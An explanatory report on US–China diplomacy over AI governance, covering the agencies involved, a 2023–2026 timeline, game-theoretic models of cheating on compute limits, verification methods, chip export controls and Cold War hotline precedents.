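# Engaging China on AI governance: obstacles, precedents and the case for working through several channels at once

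## What engagement with China on AI means and who takes part

Engagement with China on AI governance is the attempt by the United States and its partners to reach understandings with Beijing about the dangers of AI while competing with it over the same technology. Most of the understandings under discussion are modest confidence-building measures, such as notifications, hotlines or codes of conduct, that lower the risk of misunderstanding without limiting what either country may build.

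The United States and China often compete and negotiate over AI at the same time. On 15 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop buyers from getting round its chip restrictions by renting the chips in a third country's data centres. Four days later Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said the agreement would hold whatever happened in the AI race, and that American laboratories should keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use in cyberspace. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency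 Xinhua, reports Xi's calls for coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, but mentions no agreement on military decisions.

The United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI and to open an incident channel for warning each other of serious accidents or attacks involving AI. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's term for AI, while the Chinese State Council called it the "AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

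### What governments discuss under "AI governance"

Officials use "engagement with China on AI" for three rather different subjects, and a government may be keen on one while refusing to negotiate about another.

Much of the recent diplomacy concerns the safety of frontier models, those at or near the highest current level of capability. The worry is partly misuse, such as a criminal group using a model to break into a power grid or design a pathogen, and partly loss of control, where a system acts outside human direction. Both governments have addressed some of these risks in official documents. China's national cybersecurity standards committee issued an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later. The second version covers loss of control and misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it grades risks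 by severity. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a mid-2026 briefing on the agencies behind the talks, treats that document as the nearest thing China has to an official list of frontier risks. The American counterpart, an executive order of June 2026, is narrower. It set up a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of new models and encouraged developers, whose participation is voluntary, to give the government up to 30 days of access before release.

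Cyber risk is therefore the obvious common ground, but an awkward one, since each government suspects the other of hacking it. Bessent said in May 2026 that the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors (Quartz, 2026). By November, the plan was for the two sides to share testing methods and set up the alert line, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026).

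Military use raises separate questions about whether a machine may choose and attack a target, and what part AI may play in a decision to use nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the nuclear decision. The Shenzhen understanding, if Beijing reads it as Bessent does, goes further because it covers all major military operations. The September 2026 agreements also included a more traditional measure, faster work on military crisis communications, as ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Such communications would matter in a crisis whether or not AI helped cause it.

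The two governments are furthest apart on access to technology, meaning who may buy advanced chips, rent computing power or use the most capable models. Washington treats these decisions as its own to make. Chip export controls were not on the agenda when Bessent proposed the alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

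Access to models can come up in talks even when it is not on the agenda. Chinese researchers have argued that nobody can properly assess a model's safety without access to it, and the Asia Society points out that officials in Washington can easily hear this as a bid for sensitive American technology. Even an exchange on testing methods, which sounds like the least political topic available, raises that suspicion almost at once.

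The suspicion has force because the United States is ahead. In late 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind the strongest public American ones. The gap in hardware is larger. Bessent said in November that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind", though he was an official defending the chip restrictions at the time.

### Tracks and forums

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 means official talks between governments. Track 2 means unofficial talks among scholars, former officials, scientists or company staff. In Track 1.5 talks, serving officials join outside experts in a private capacity, which lets them try out an idea without committing their government to it. Track 2 meetings cannot bind anyone, and their value comes from who attends and whom those people advise at home. The computer scientist Andrew Yao, for example, has signed joint statements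 with Western scientists on limits that AI systems should never cross, and helped to convene China's AI safety association.

Forums also differ in how many states they admit. A bilateral forum has two, as in the first official US–China talks on AI, held in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes those talks as closer to preparing for negotiations than to negotiating. A small-group forum consists of states chosen by a host or a founding circle. Examples include the AI safety summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and the supplier clubs in which makers of a sensitive technology agree on common export rules. A universal forum, above all the United Nations, is open to every state, which gives its decisions a legitimacy that two rivals cannot supply by themselves. Universal membership also makes decisions slow,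 and under a consensus rule any one state can block them.

In September 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson was asked whether the dialogue with Washington would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. The spokesperson replied that the UN should be the "main channel", but added that China was willing to keep talking to the United States (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). China also builds its own groupings. It formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly from the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, according to Asia Times, and it has promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in the same city.

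The United States can agree on a position with its partners before or during talks with Beijing, which is called allied coordination. Advocates of a multi-track approach would combine this with direct talks, UN forums and unofficial dialogue, using each for what it does best. They argue that this is a safer way to engage Beijing than direct talks alone.

### Who acts for the United States

Four parts of the American government matter most, and their responsibilities overlap.

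The White House has the power to decide, but several of its offices compete to advise it. The National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defence policy for the president, led the 2024 talks in Geneva together with a State Department envoy. The Office of the National Cyber Director helped draft the June 2026 executive order and has sought the lead on frontier models, although it normally defends networks. The Office of Science and Technology Policy has mostly promoted AI.

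The Treasury runs the current talks, which is a little surprising because it has no long record in AI and only a small staff for the subject. Bessent leads because Trump put him in charge of the trade negotiations with China, and the AI dialogue grew out of those. The Treasury has since become involved in restrictions on access too. The November rule on rented chips came out under Commerce's name, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it and directed its release. So the department that asks Beijing to cooperate on safety also helps write the restrictions that Beijing resents. This could help a negotiator trade one for the other, but Washington has so far refused to do so.

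The State Department has the arms-control specialists. Its Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence and Stability is responsible for escalation risk and emerging technology, so it is the natural place for talks on military AI. The position held by the envoy who went to Geneva ended with the change of administration in 2025.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers export controls, deciding which chips may leave the country and on what terms. The department also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, which tests models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let CAISI evaluate their systems, and the Asia Society considers it the government's largest pool of expertise in model testing. CAISI cannot license a model or stop a release, and its political position is weak. In April 2026 the White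 House removed its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told the centre to pause publication of its evaluations.

Some of the most relevant experience lies outside all four. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risk in a Top Secret setting since April 2024.

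### Who acts for China

The foreign ministry speaks for China in international talks on AI, and its department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation in Geneva. In May 2026 the ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed on a new government dialogue (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The ministry can set out principles, but it lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct domestic regulators, and it relies on outside experts, notably at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

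The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has far more direct power over companies. It regulates online content, algorithms and much of data security, and developers of generative AI services must clear its filing and registration system. Its head, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department. When its officials say "AI security", they probably include control of information, which US negotiators will not want to endorse.

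The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology is responsible for industrial policy and technical standards. The Ministry of Science and Technology funds research and has sent a vice minister to international meetings on AI safety, including the 2025 Paris summit. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, steers investment in data centres and has been gaining influence over AI policy generally.

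China's commerce ministry manages the country's export controls and takes part in the trade talks, which has given it a role in AI diplomacy that it would not have gained through its expertise. In September 2026 its spokesperson said that China and the United States had held their "first dialogue" on AI under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments had already held a dialogue on AI outside that mechanism.

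The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua's governance institute, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Its founders unveiled it around the Paris summit in February 2025. Foreigners sometimes mistake it for the Chinese equivalent of CAISI. Several members test models, but the association itself does not. The Beijing academy, one of the more capable technical partners, would be awkward to invite because the United States has put it on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that face special export restrictions.

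The army and the security ministries are less visible in these talks, but any Chinese promise about military AI or cyberattacks means little without them.

In both capitals, the people who can evaluate a frontier model mostly lack the power to commit their government, while those with that power cannot evaluate the model. The Asia Society calls this an "expertise-authority gap". Its briefing concludes that an endorsement by leaders produces a channel but not a lasting process, and expects building one to take at least one to two years. Events since then fit this reasonably well. The leaders could agree on an incident channel in September without settling who tests what, because a warning line needs little more than a duty officer and permission to call. Sharing test methods is harder, since someone must know which results are dangerous to reveal. Beijing wanted technical rather than political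 talks, yet in July it still needed about a month of internal consultation to decide which ministries to send, according to a source cited by Quartz.

### Main events, 2023 to November 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2023 | The Netherlands hosts the first summit on military AI, in The Hague |
| October 2023 | China launches its Global AI Governance Initiative |
| November 2023 | Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park |
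| 14 May 2024 | The US and China hold their first official talks on AI, in Geneva |
| May 2024 | South Korea and Britain host the second AI summit, in Seoul |
| September 2024 | China issues its AI Safety Governance Framework |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi affirm human control over the use of nuclear weapons |
| February 2025 | France hosts the AI Action Summit in Paris; CnAISDA makes its debut |
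| July 2025 | China releases its Global AI Governance Action Plan |
| August 2025 | The UN General Assembly creates a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI |
| November 2025 | Xi promotes the World AI Cooperation Organization at the APEC summit |
| February 2026 | India hosts the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi |
| 13–15 May 2026 | Trump visits Beijing; the leaders agree on a government dialogue on AI |
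| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs an executive order on testing frontier models |
| 17 July 2026 | China forms AI partnerships with 28 nations in Shanghai |
| 20 September 2026 | The US proposes an AI incident alert system to China |
| 23–25 September 2026 | Xi visits the US; the two sides agree on a dialogue and an incident channel |
| 15 November 2026 | The US restricts remote access to advanced AI chips |
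| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |

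## Why agreement between rivals on AI is hard

Each government gave up little in the understandings of September and November 2026, since a warning line does not slow any laboratory down. Agreement gets much harder once a government has to give something up and trust its rival to do the same.

### The temptation to cheat

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded a secret weapons programme, which Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. The treaty had no inspections, and Soviet leaders evidently thought the advantage worth the small risk of exposure. A simple game shows when a government might make the same choice about AI.

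Suppose the United States and China agree to limit the size of training runs, and each decides every year whether to keep to the limit. The payoffs below are invented for illustration, and the American payoff comes first.

| | China keeps the limit | China cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **US keeps the limit** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **US cheats** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the two sides play only once, each does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat and get 1 instead of 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Playing again every year can sustain the agreement, because a cheat risks losing later cooperation. Let p be the yearly chance of catching a cheat, and suppose that discovery ends cooperation for good. Let d, between 0 and 1, be the weight a government gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's.

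A government that always keeps the limit earns 3 a year, worth 3/(1 − d) in total. A government that cheats earns 5 in the first year. After that, with probability 1 − p, nobody has noticed and it can go on as before. With probability p cooperation is over, and both sides earn 1 a year from then on, worth 1/(1 − d). The total value of cheating, V, is therefore

V = 5 + d[(1 − p)V + p/(1 − d)].

Keeping the limit pays when 3/(1 − d) is at least as large as V, which simplifies to d(1 + p) ≥ 1.

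| Weight on next year (d) | Chance of detection needed each year (p) |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.43 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 |

Below 0.5, even certain detection is not enough.

The weight d reflects both impatience and the chance that there will be a next round worth playing. A government that sees a 40 per cent chance each year that somebody will win the AI race for good has a d of 0.6 at most, and will keep its word only if inspectors have at least a two-in-three chance of catching it each year. If it expects the contest to last for decades, a one-in-nine chance may be enough. Believing that the next few years are decisive raises the chance of detection needed, even if the belief is wrong.

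Rivals may not cooperate even when the incentives favour it. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) notes that mutual cheating remains an equilibrium of any repeated prisoner's dilemma. Which outcome the players reach depends on what each expects of the other. Communication can change those expectations, which is one reason to hold non-binding talks.

Cooperation is easier if the main danger is an accident that would hurt both countries, such as a system escaping human control. Cheating while the other side keeps the limit might then yield only 2, less than the 3 from mutual restraint. If both cheat, each gets 1, and a side that keeps the limit alone gets 0. If q is the chance that the other side keeps the limit, keeping it yields 3q on average and cheating yields 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Restraint is better when q is above 0.5, so each side needs only to think the other more likely than not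 to cooperate.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is a "trust dilemma" of this kind. In its example, the United States is about to build such a system and believes there is a 20 per cent chance that China will go ahead even if the United States holds back. The United States considers a Chinese victory and a loss of control equally bad. If it weighs only those two disasters, it should build the system only if it thinks the risk of losing control of it is below 20 per cent.

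In a trust dilemma, a government that expects the other to race does best to race too, so public talk of a race can do damage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that so far only Washington appears to promote the idea of a race to superintelligence, and that doing so could provoke Beijing into joining one. This claim is only about superintelligence. In AI more broadly, China has had an official goal since 2017 of becoming a world leader by 2030, and it competes hard for customers and talent.

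Governments probably fear both defeat and disaster. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) gives an example that accounts for both fears. If winning is worth at most one and a half times as much as cooperating, and an uncontrolled race carries at least a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, a government would need odds of about three to one on winning before breaking an agreement made sense. Detecting violations quickly helps by lowering the violator's odds of winning. A government that valued victory at ten times as much as cooperation would reach a different answer, and the example doesn't show which valuation leaders hold.

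Detection also costs money, and the time in which it is useful may shrink. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a 36-month pause between a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower would need 12 months of secret work to overtake the halted leader. A pause that both respect is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret breakout 3.2 and an open race 1.0. With those payoffs, a 32 per cent chance of timely discovery is enough to make cheating unattractive. The necessary monitoring initially costs each country about 0.86, which is less than the 1.5 each gains by pausing instead of racing.

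Meanwhile both countries keep installing chips. In the model, computing power doubles every six months, so by month 24 the follower could catch up in under six months. The monitors would have to work about twice as fast, at a cost of 1.80, which is more than the 1.5 that each country gains by pausing instead of racing. The agreement stops being sustainable before then, after about 19 months. At half the monitoring cost it lasts almost 32 months, and at double the cost it never starts. Gan chose these values for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts, but the mechanism requires little more than growing computing power and monitoring costs that do not fall.

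In the same model, agreement appears harder between near-equals. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months to catch up. A clear American lead would give Washington more time to react. But if that lead also means the United States would do better in an open race, China gains less from a pause and has more reason to break it.

### What inspectors could check

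An agreement would ideally ban dangerous AI directly, but nobody yet understands the dangers well enough to write such a rule. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) therefore proposes checking for large training runs. These runs need thousands of specialised chips, which are easier to find than a hazardous capability.

New chips are the easiest part to track, because few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-speed memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre.

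Chips already in use are harder to account for. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Further work could probably trace many of the rest, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that something like a million would still be missing. Whether anyone could find a hidden site depends on its size, which researchers measure in equivalents of the H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022:

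| Size of site | What an observer could see, if nobody hides it |
|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s, about 10 megawatts | Large water-cooling plant, unusual on a building of that size and visible by satellite |
| 1,000 H100s | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 100 H100s | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

One automated classifier of satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all those below. A state that tried to hide a data centre could conceal a larger one, and Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Their estimate rests on a single piece of open research, and intelligence agencies may see more than they disclose.

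Finding a data centre does not reveal what its chips are computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to find out. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use devices attached from outside, one to tap the data passing between chips and the other to measure signs of activity such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower schemes, staff interviews and espionage. The paper covers only the use of thousands of chips over several months.

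Governments could set up the whistleblower schemes and interviews fairly quickly, but these work only if some of the people with inside knowledge are willing to talk or unable to lie. The monitoring devices could provide firmer evidence, but engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of them. Each side would also have to trust equipment that the other might have tampered with. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes to avoid this problem by recording a cluster's traffic without a processor that both sides trust. Inspectors would then have raw evidence of what the chips did, but would still have to work out whether anyone broke a rule.

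Advances in software leave much less to inspect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites research finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. No known method could find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so a secret programme would eventually need bigger tests, which are easier to spot. Scher lists 28 ways of policing research, from AI review of a company's code to sting operations, and several would be hard to accept even inside one country.

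A finished model is even harder to control. Its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are stored in a computer file that can be copied without satellites detecting it. Military use is also hard to monitor, because a model that drafts supply reports can also help to choose targets. Keeping the promise to involve humans in military decisions depends on what happens in a command post, and counting chips would not show whether an officer had weighed the model's advice or merely approved it.

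Verification also carries a security risk. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger a state. Gan leaves this risk out of the model, and for Beijing it may be the largest drawback of verification. Chinese officials have long argued in nuclear diplomacy that transparency about capabilities favours the stronger party. An inspector in a Chinese data centre would learn how well China's own chips work, which American officials enforcing export controls would very much like to know. American companies worry that inspectors might steal their models.

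### Safety research that also makes models stronger

During the Cold War, Washington helped a rival make its nuclear weapons safer with locks. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that similar help with AI is a harder first step, because many techniques that make AI safer also make it more capable.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, is a clear example of safety research that can serve other purposes. It can make a model more polite, more useful or more loyal to the Communist Party, depending on who does the rating. A test that measures how well a model hacks can also be used to train models to hack. Research into how models work internally, which might one day prove a system safe, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which are especially valuable to Chinese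 developers short of chips.

Sharing better safety methods with China might also put AI into Chinese weapons sooner, because an army is more willing to use a more reliable model. American officials once refused to share locks for nuclear weapons with Pakistan for a similar reason, fearing that firmer control would encourage it to keep its weapons at higher readiness.

RAND partly accepts the objection that China's researchers will discover most of these methods anyway, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress speeds up. That argument is weaker for learning from human feedback, where little is left to withhold because American laboratories published the basic method years ago and Chinese companies use it routinely. A new set of hacking tests could more plausibly be kept secret, but the two governments now plan to exchange testing methods.

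Sun, a fellow at Tsinghua University, and Zhang, a research assistant at Peking University, give a Chinese view of the same exchange in *AI: What Should Be Discussed?* (2024). They see the two countries' strengths as complementary, with the United States ahead in basic research and large models, and China ahead in data and practical uses. They argue that cooperation on model design and training data would help both sides find and reduce risks. In Washington, such a proposal raises the familiar suspicion that China is trying to acquire American technology.

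RAND suggests working on less technical subjects, such as risk-management procedures, "red lines" for dangerous behaviour and incident reporting. China may have more to teach here, since all three of its AI regulations in force at the time required some form of incident reporting, and that experience is relevant to the new incident channel. Gan offers a more ambitious reply to the dual-use worry. In Gan's model, a pause lasts about 25 months instead of 19 if both countries commit to the same amount of safety research and can verify it, because cooperation becomes more valuable and a breakout less tempting. This result depends on separating safety work from capability work, which RAND doubts can be done.

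### Talks that stop over other quarrels

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. China responded by cancelling three sets of military talks, including one on safety at sea, and suspending cooperation on climate change, drugs and other matters. The US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said that suspending climate cooperation punished the whole world. Beijing saw the visit as a serious breach of its sovereignty that Washington had allowed despite repeated warnings, and did not think relations could continue as normal.

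In July 2024, China suspended consultations with the United States on arms control and non-proliferation after only one round, held the previous November. The foreign ministry blamed continued American arms sales to Taiwan, which it said had ruined the political atmosphere. The State Department accused China of following Russia in making arms control depend on other disputes. Each side blames the other for linking the issues. Washington wants to keep talks on common dangers separate from the rest of the relationship, while Beijing sees no reason to reward a government that, in its view, is harming its core interests.

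The United States has also struggled to reach Chinese officials during crises. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, the American ambassador tried for hours to reach Chinese officials by telephone. Kurt Campbell, the senior White House official for Asia, said in 2021 that an existing hotline had sometimes rung for hours in an empty room. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon on 4 February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from Lloyd Austin, the US defence secretary. His ministry said the shooting-down had not created a proper atmosphere for talks.

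A slow chain of command may explain some of the silence, since a Chinese officer is unlikely to speak to the Pentagon before the party leadership has decided its position. Chinese analysts have also made a strategic argument, suggesting that dependable hotlines encourage American ships and aircraft to operate close to China by making it safer to do so. RAND's reasoning about safer models is much the same.

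The new AI channel is vulnerable to these habits. China's commerce ministry counts the AI dialogue as part of the trade consultations, and the future of the tariff truce was still undecided after the Shenzhen meeting, AsiaOne reported. Sun and Zhang add that government talks on AI tend to get stuck on American sanctions, leaving less attention for the dangers they were supposed to discuss. They call it contradictory to hold a dialogue while "engaging in suppression".

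Linkage has limits, however. Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, four months after China stopped the arms-control talks. Beijing seems to choose which channel to close according to the signal it wants to send, and a promise made by the leaders is harder to give up than a meeting of officials.

### Restrictions on chips, models and know-how

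The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, arguing that they could strengthen the Chinese military. Chinese companies got around the restrictions legally by renting the same chips in other countries, and smugglers brought chips into China. On 16 November 2026, three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department announced a rule that addresses both renting and smuggling.

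Companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil now need American licences to receive the most advanced chips, because the US Commerce Department sees a high risk that the chips will end up in China. Data centres anywhere in the world need a licence to supply large amounts of computing power from such chips to companies headquartered in China, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). The timing of these rules may have had domestic causes. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) says the department was under pressure after reports that it had ignored smuggling, but adds that Trump often threatens technology measures before meeting Xi.

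China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and an attempt to apply American law abroad, as Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports. It also said the rule went against understandings between the two countries. Although the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), the leaders still met.

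The controls may also weaken chip tracking, the best tool for verification. Inspectors can track new chips because few firms make them, but the controls give China a strong reason to build its own supply chain. Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chip it can buy under licence, while it tried to develop domestic ones. Koopmanschap and Barten, however, do not expect chipmaking to disperse in the coming years.

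Two months before the chip rule, American security agencies accused Chinese companies of taking know-how from American models through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) call distillation a legitimate research technique in general, but allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI used it on an industrial scale, extracting billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from American systems since at least late 2024. The agencies say the companies broke the American firms' terms by sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers and routing requests through a grey market of proxies. They think the Chinese government was "likely" aware.

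China's foreign ministry rejected the US advisory on distillation (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). The dispute makes safety cooperation awkward because testing a model thoroughly, like distilling it, means sending it a great many questions and recording the answers. An American company that has just been told to look out for Chinese queries will hesitate to let Chinese evaluators test its models.

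In October, Beijing drafted export controls of its own, which would add 40 technologies to China's export catalogue, 23 of them in AI. The proposal would ban the export of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents designed for defence or critical infrastructure. Models with at least two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, used as a measure of its size) or with certain world-leading capabilities could face restrictions, according to Chan (2026), in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*.

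The draft would still let foreign customers use Chinese models through apps and websites, and it would exempt technology already public through open-source releases, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Exporters had to start registering certain transfers immediately, while the ministry took comments until 15 November.

China presents its draft export controls as a routine revision aimed at no particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Analysts in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) argue that a country that used to import technology and now also exports it needs such a list. An outside analyst quoted by Chan instead sees the draft as a response to Western restrictions. The commerce ministry's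 reasons include national security, preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control, and American officials could defend their chip rules in almost the same words.

Each government treats its own controls as security measures and the other's as aggression. If the Chinese draft takes effect as written, specialists who want to exchange a model or a technical method for testing may first have to satisfy export officials in both countries.

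### What each side counts as a risk

Even with trust and good inspectors, the two governments would have to agree on what they were trying to prevent. China's 2023 rules require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion of state power. A 2024 technical standard calls for developers to test for such content as part of security assessment, so a Chinese regulator would consider a chatbot that frankly discusses the 1989 Tiananmen killings to have failed a safety test.

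American testing also has a political side. When the Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated DeepSeek's models in September 2025, it found that they repeated misleading Communist Party narratives about four times as often as American models did. Beijing can fairly ask why this is a security matter when its own concern with content is not. One difference is that the Chinese regulator can keep a service off the market, while the American centre publishes findings and cannot ban a model.

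The two countries' positions are closer on other dangers. Sun and Zhang want talks to cover loss of control over very advanced AI and misuse by non-state actors, both of which worry Washington. But their agenda also includes bias, unemployment and the effects of rivalry between states, which makes it much wider than that of the Trump administration, which concentrates on cyberattacks and powerful models. A wide agenda gives negotiators more chances to find common ground, but it also lets them avoid the hardest subjects.

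China also treats exclusion from AI as a harm in its own right. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi launched in October 2023, holds that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size or political system, and opposes technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures". Chinese diplomats often speak of development rights. On this view, talks on AI governance should treat American chip controls as a problem to solve, and many developing countries have their own reasons to agree, but Washington still refuses to negotiate over them.

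The United States and China also disagree about who should set the rules. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025), written for the American nuclear laboratory Sandia, finds a lasting division over the role of the United Nations and the values that governance should express. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation could paralyse AI development, and Camp and Bachman took his remarks as a sign that the administration might turn away from multilateral governance altogether. China wants governance centred on the UN, where it can expect more support for development rights than in a group of US allies.

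## US–Soviet arms control: hotlines, naval rules and inspections

The United States and the Soviet Union had quarrels at least as deep as those between the United States and China, yet they found ways to make their rivalry less dangerous. Four of their measures come up often in discussions of AI, and each required more trust than the one before. The hotline of 1963 obliged each government only to deliver the other's messages. In the Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972, the two navies accepted rules on how their ships and aircraft should behave near one another. In the 1960s Washington also let Moscow know about coded locks for nuclear weapons, giving its rival knowledge that Washington could never take back. In 1987 the two governments agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles and let each other's inspectors watch.

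### The hotline

In October 1962 John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had to settle a confrontation over Soviet missiles in Cuba through embassies and telegraph offices. A message between the capitals could take up to 12 hours, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone*. On 27 October Kennedy's advisers had two contradictory statements from Khrushchev and had to work out which he had sent first. The next day Khrushchev announced by radio that he would withdraw the missiles, and Kennedy answered the broadcast before the official text had reached him (Kennedy, 1962, *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*).

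The economist Thomas Schelling and the magazine editor Jess Gorkin proposed a direct line between Washington and Moscow in 1958, as Simon and Simon (2017) recount in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*, but negotiations stalled until the Cuban missile crisis. The United States proposed a link in December 1962, the Soviet Union accepted in April 1963, and the two governments signed the hotline agreement on 20 June. Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, calls it their first bilateral arms-control agreement.

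The hotline carried typed text, because a telephone call seemed more likely to produce outbursts, clumsy phrases and mistranslations. Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* describes a cable circuit from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier. Each side wrote in its own language. Under the annex to the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), published by the Federation of American Scientists, each gave the other four sets of teleprinters. Each also prepared the code tapes for its own outgoing messages and delivered them to the other's embassy, so neither had to reveal how it protected the rest of its secret traffic.

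Simon and Simon count 11 known episodes in which either side used the hotline during the Cold War. The first was the war of June 1967 between Israel and its Arab neighbours, when Washington and Moscow exchanged 20 messages in six days. On 6 June Lyndon Johnson complained to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the Soviet press was accusing American forces of taking part, and reminded him that he knew where the American carriers were. Moscow asked its ships in the Mediterranean, which confirmed the American account, and the accusation disappeared from Soviet media. Two days later Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty. Johnson told Kosygin over the hotline, and Kosygin passed the information on to Egypt.

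On 10 June, however, Kosygin used the line to threaten military action unless Israel stopped fighting within hours. Johnson responded by moving the US Sixth Fleet closer to Syria. Miller points out that the danger passed partly because Israel had already captured the Golan Heights and was ready to stop. Later presidents also used the line to apply pressure. Henry Kissinger wrote that the White House sent a message during the 1971 India–Pakistan war "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow.

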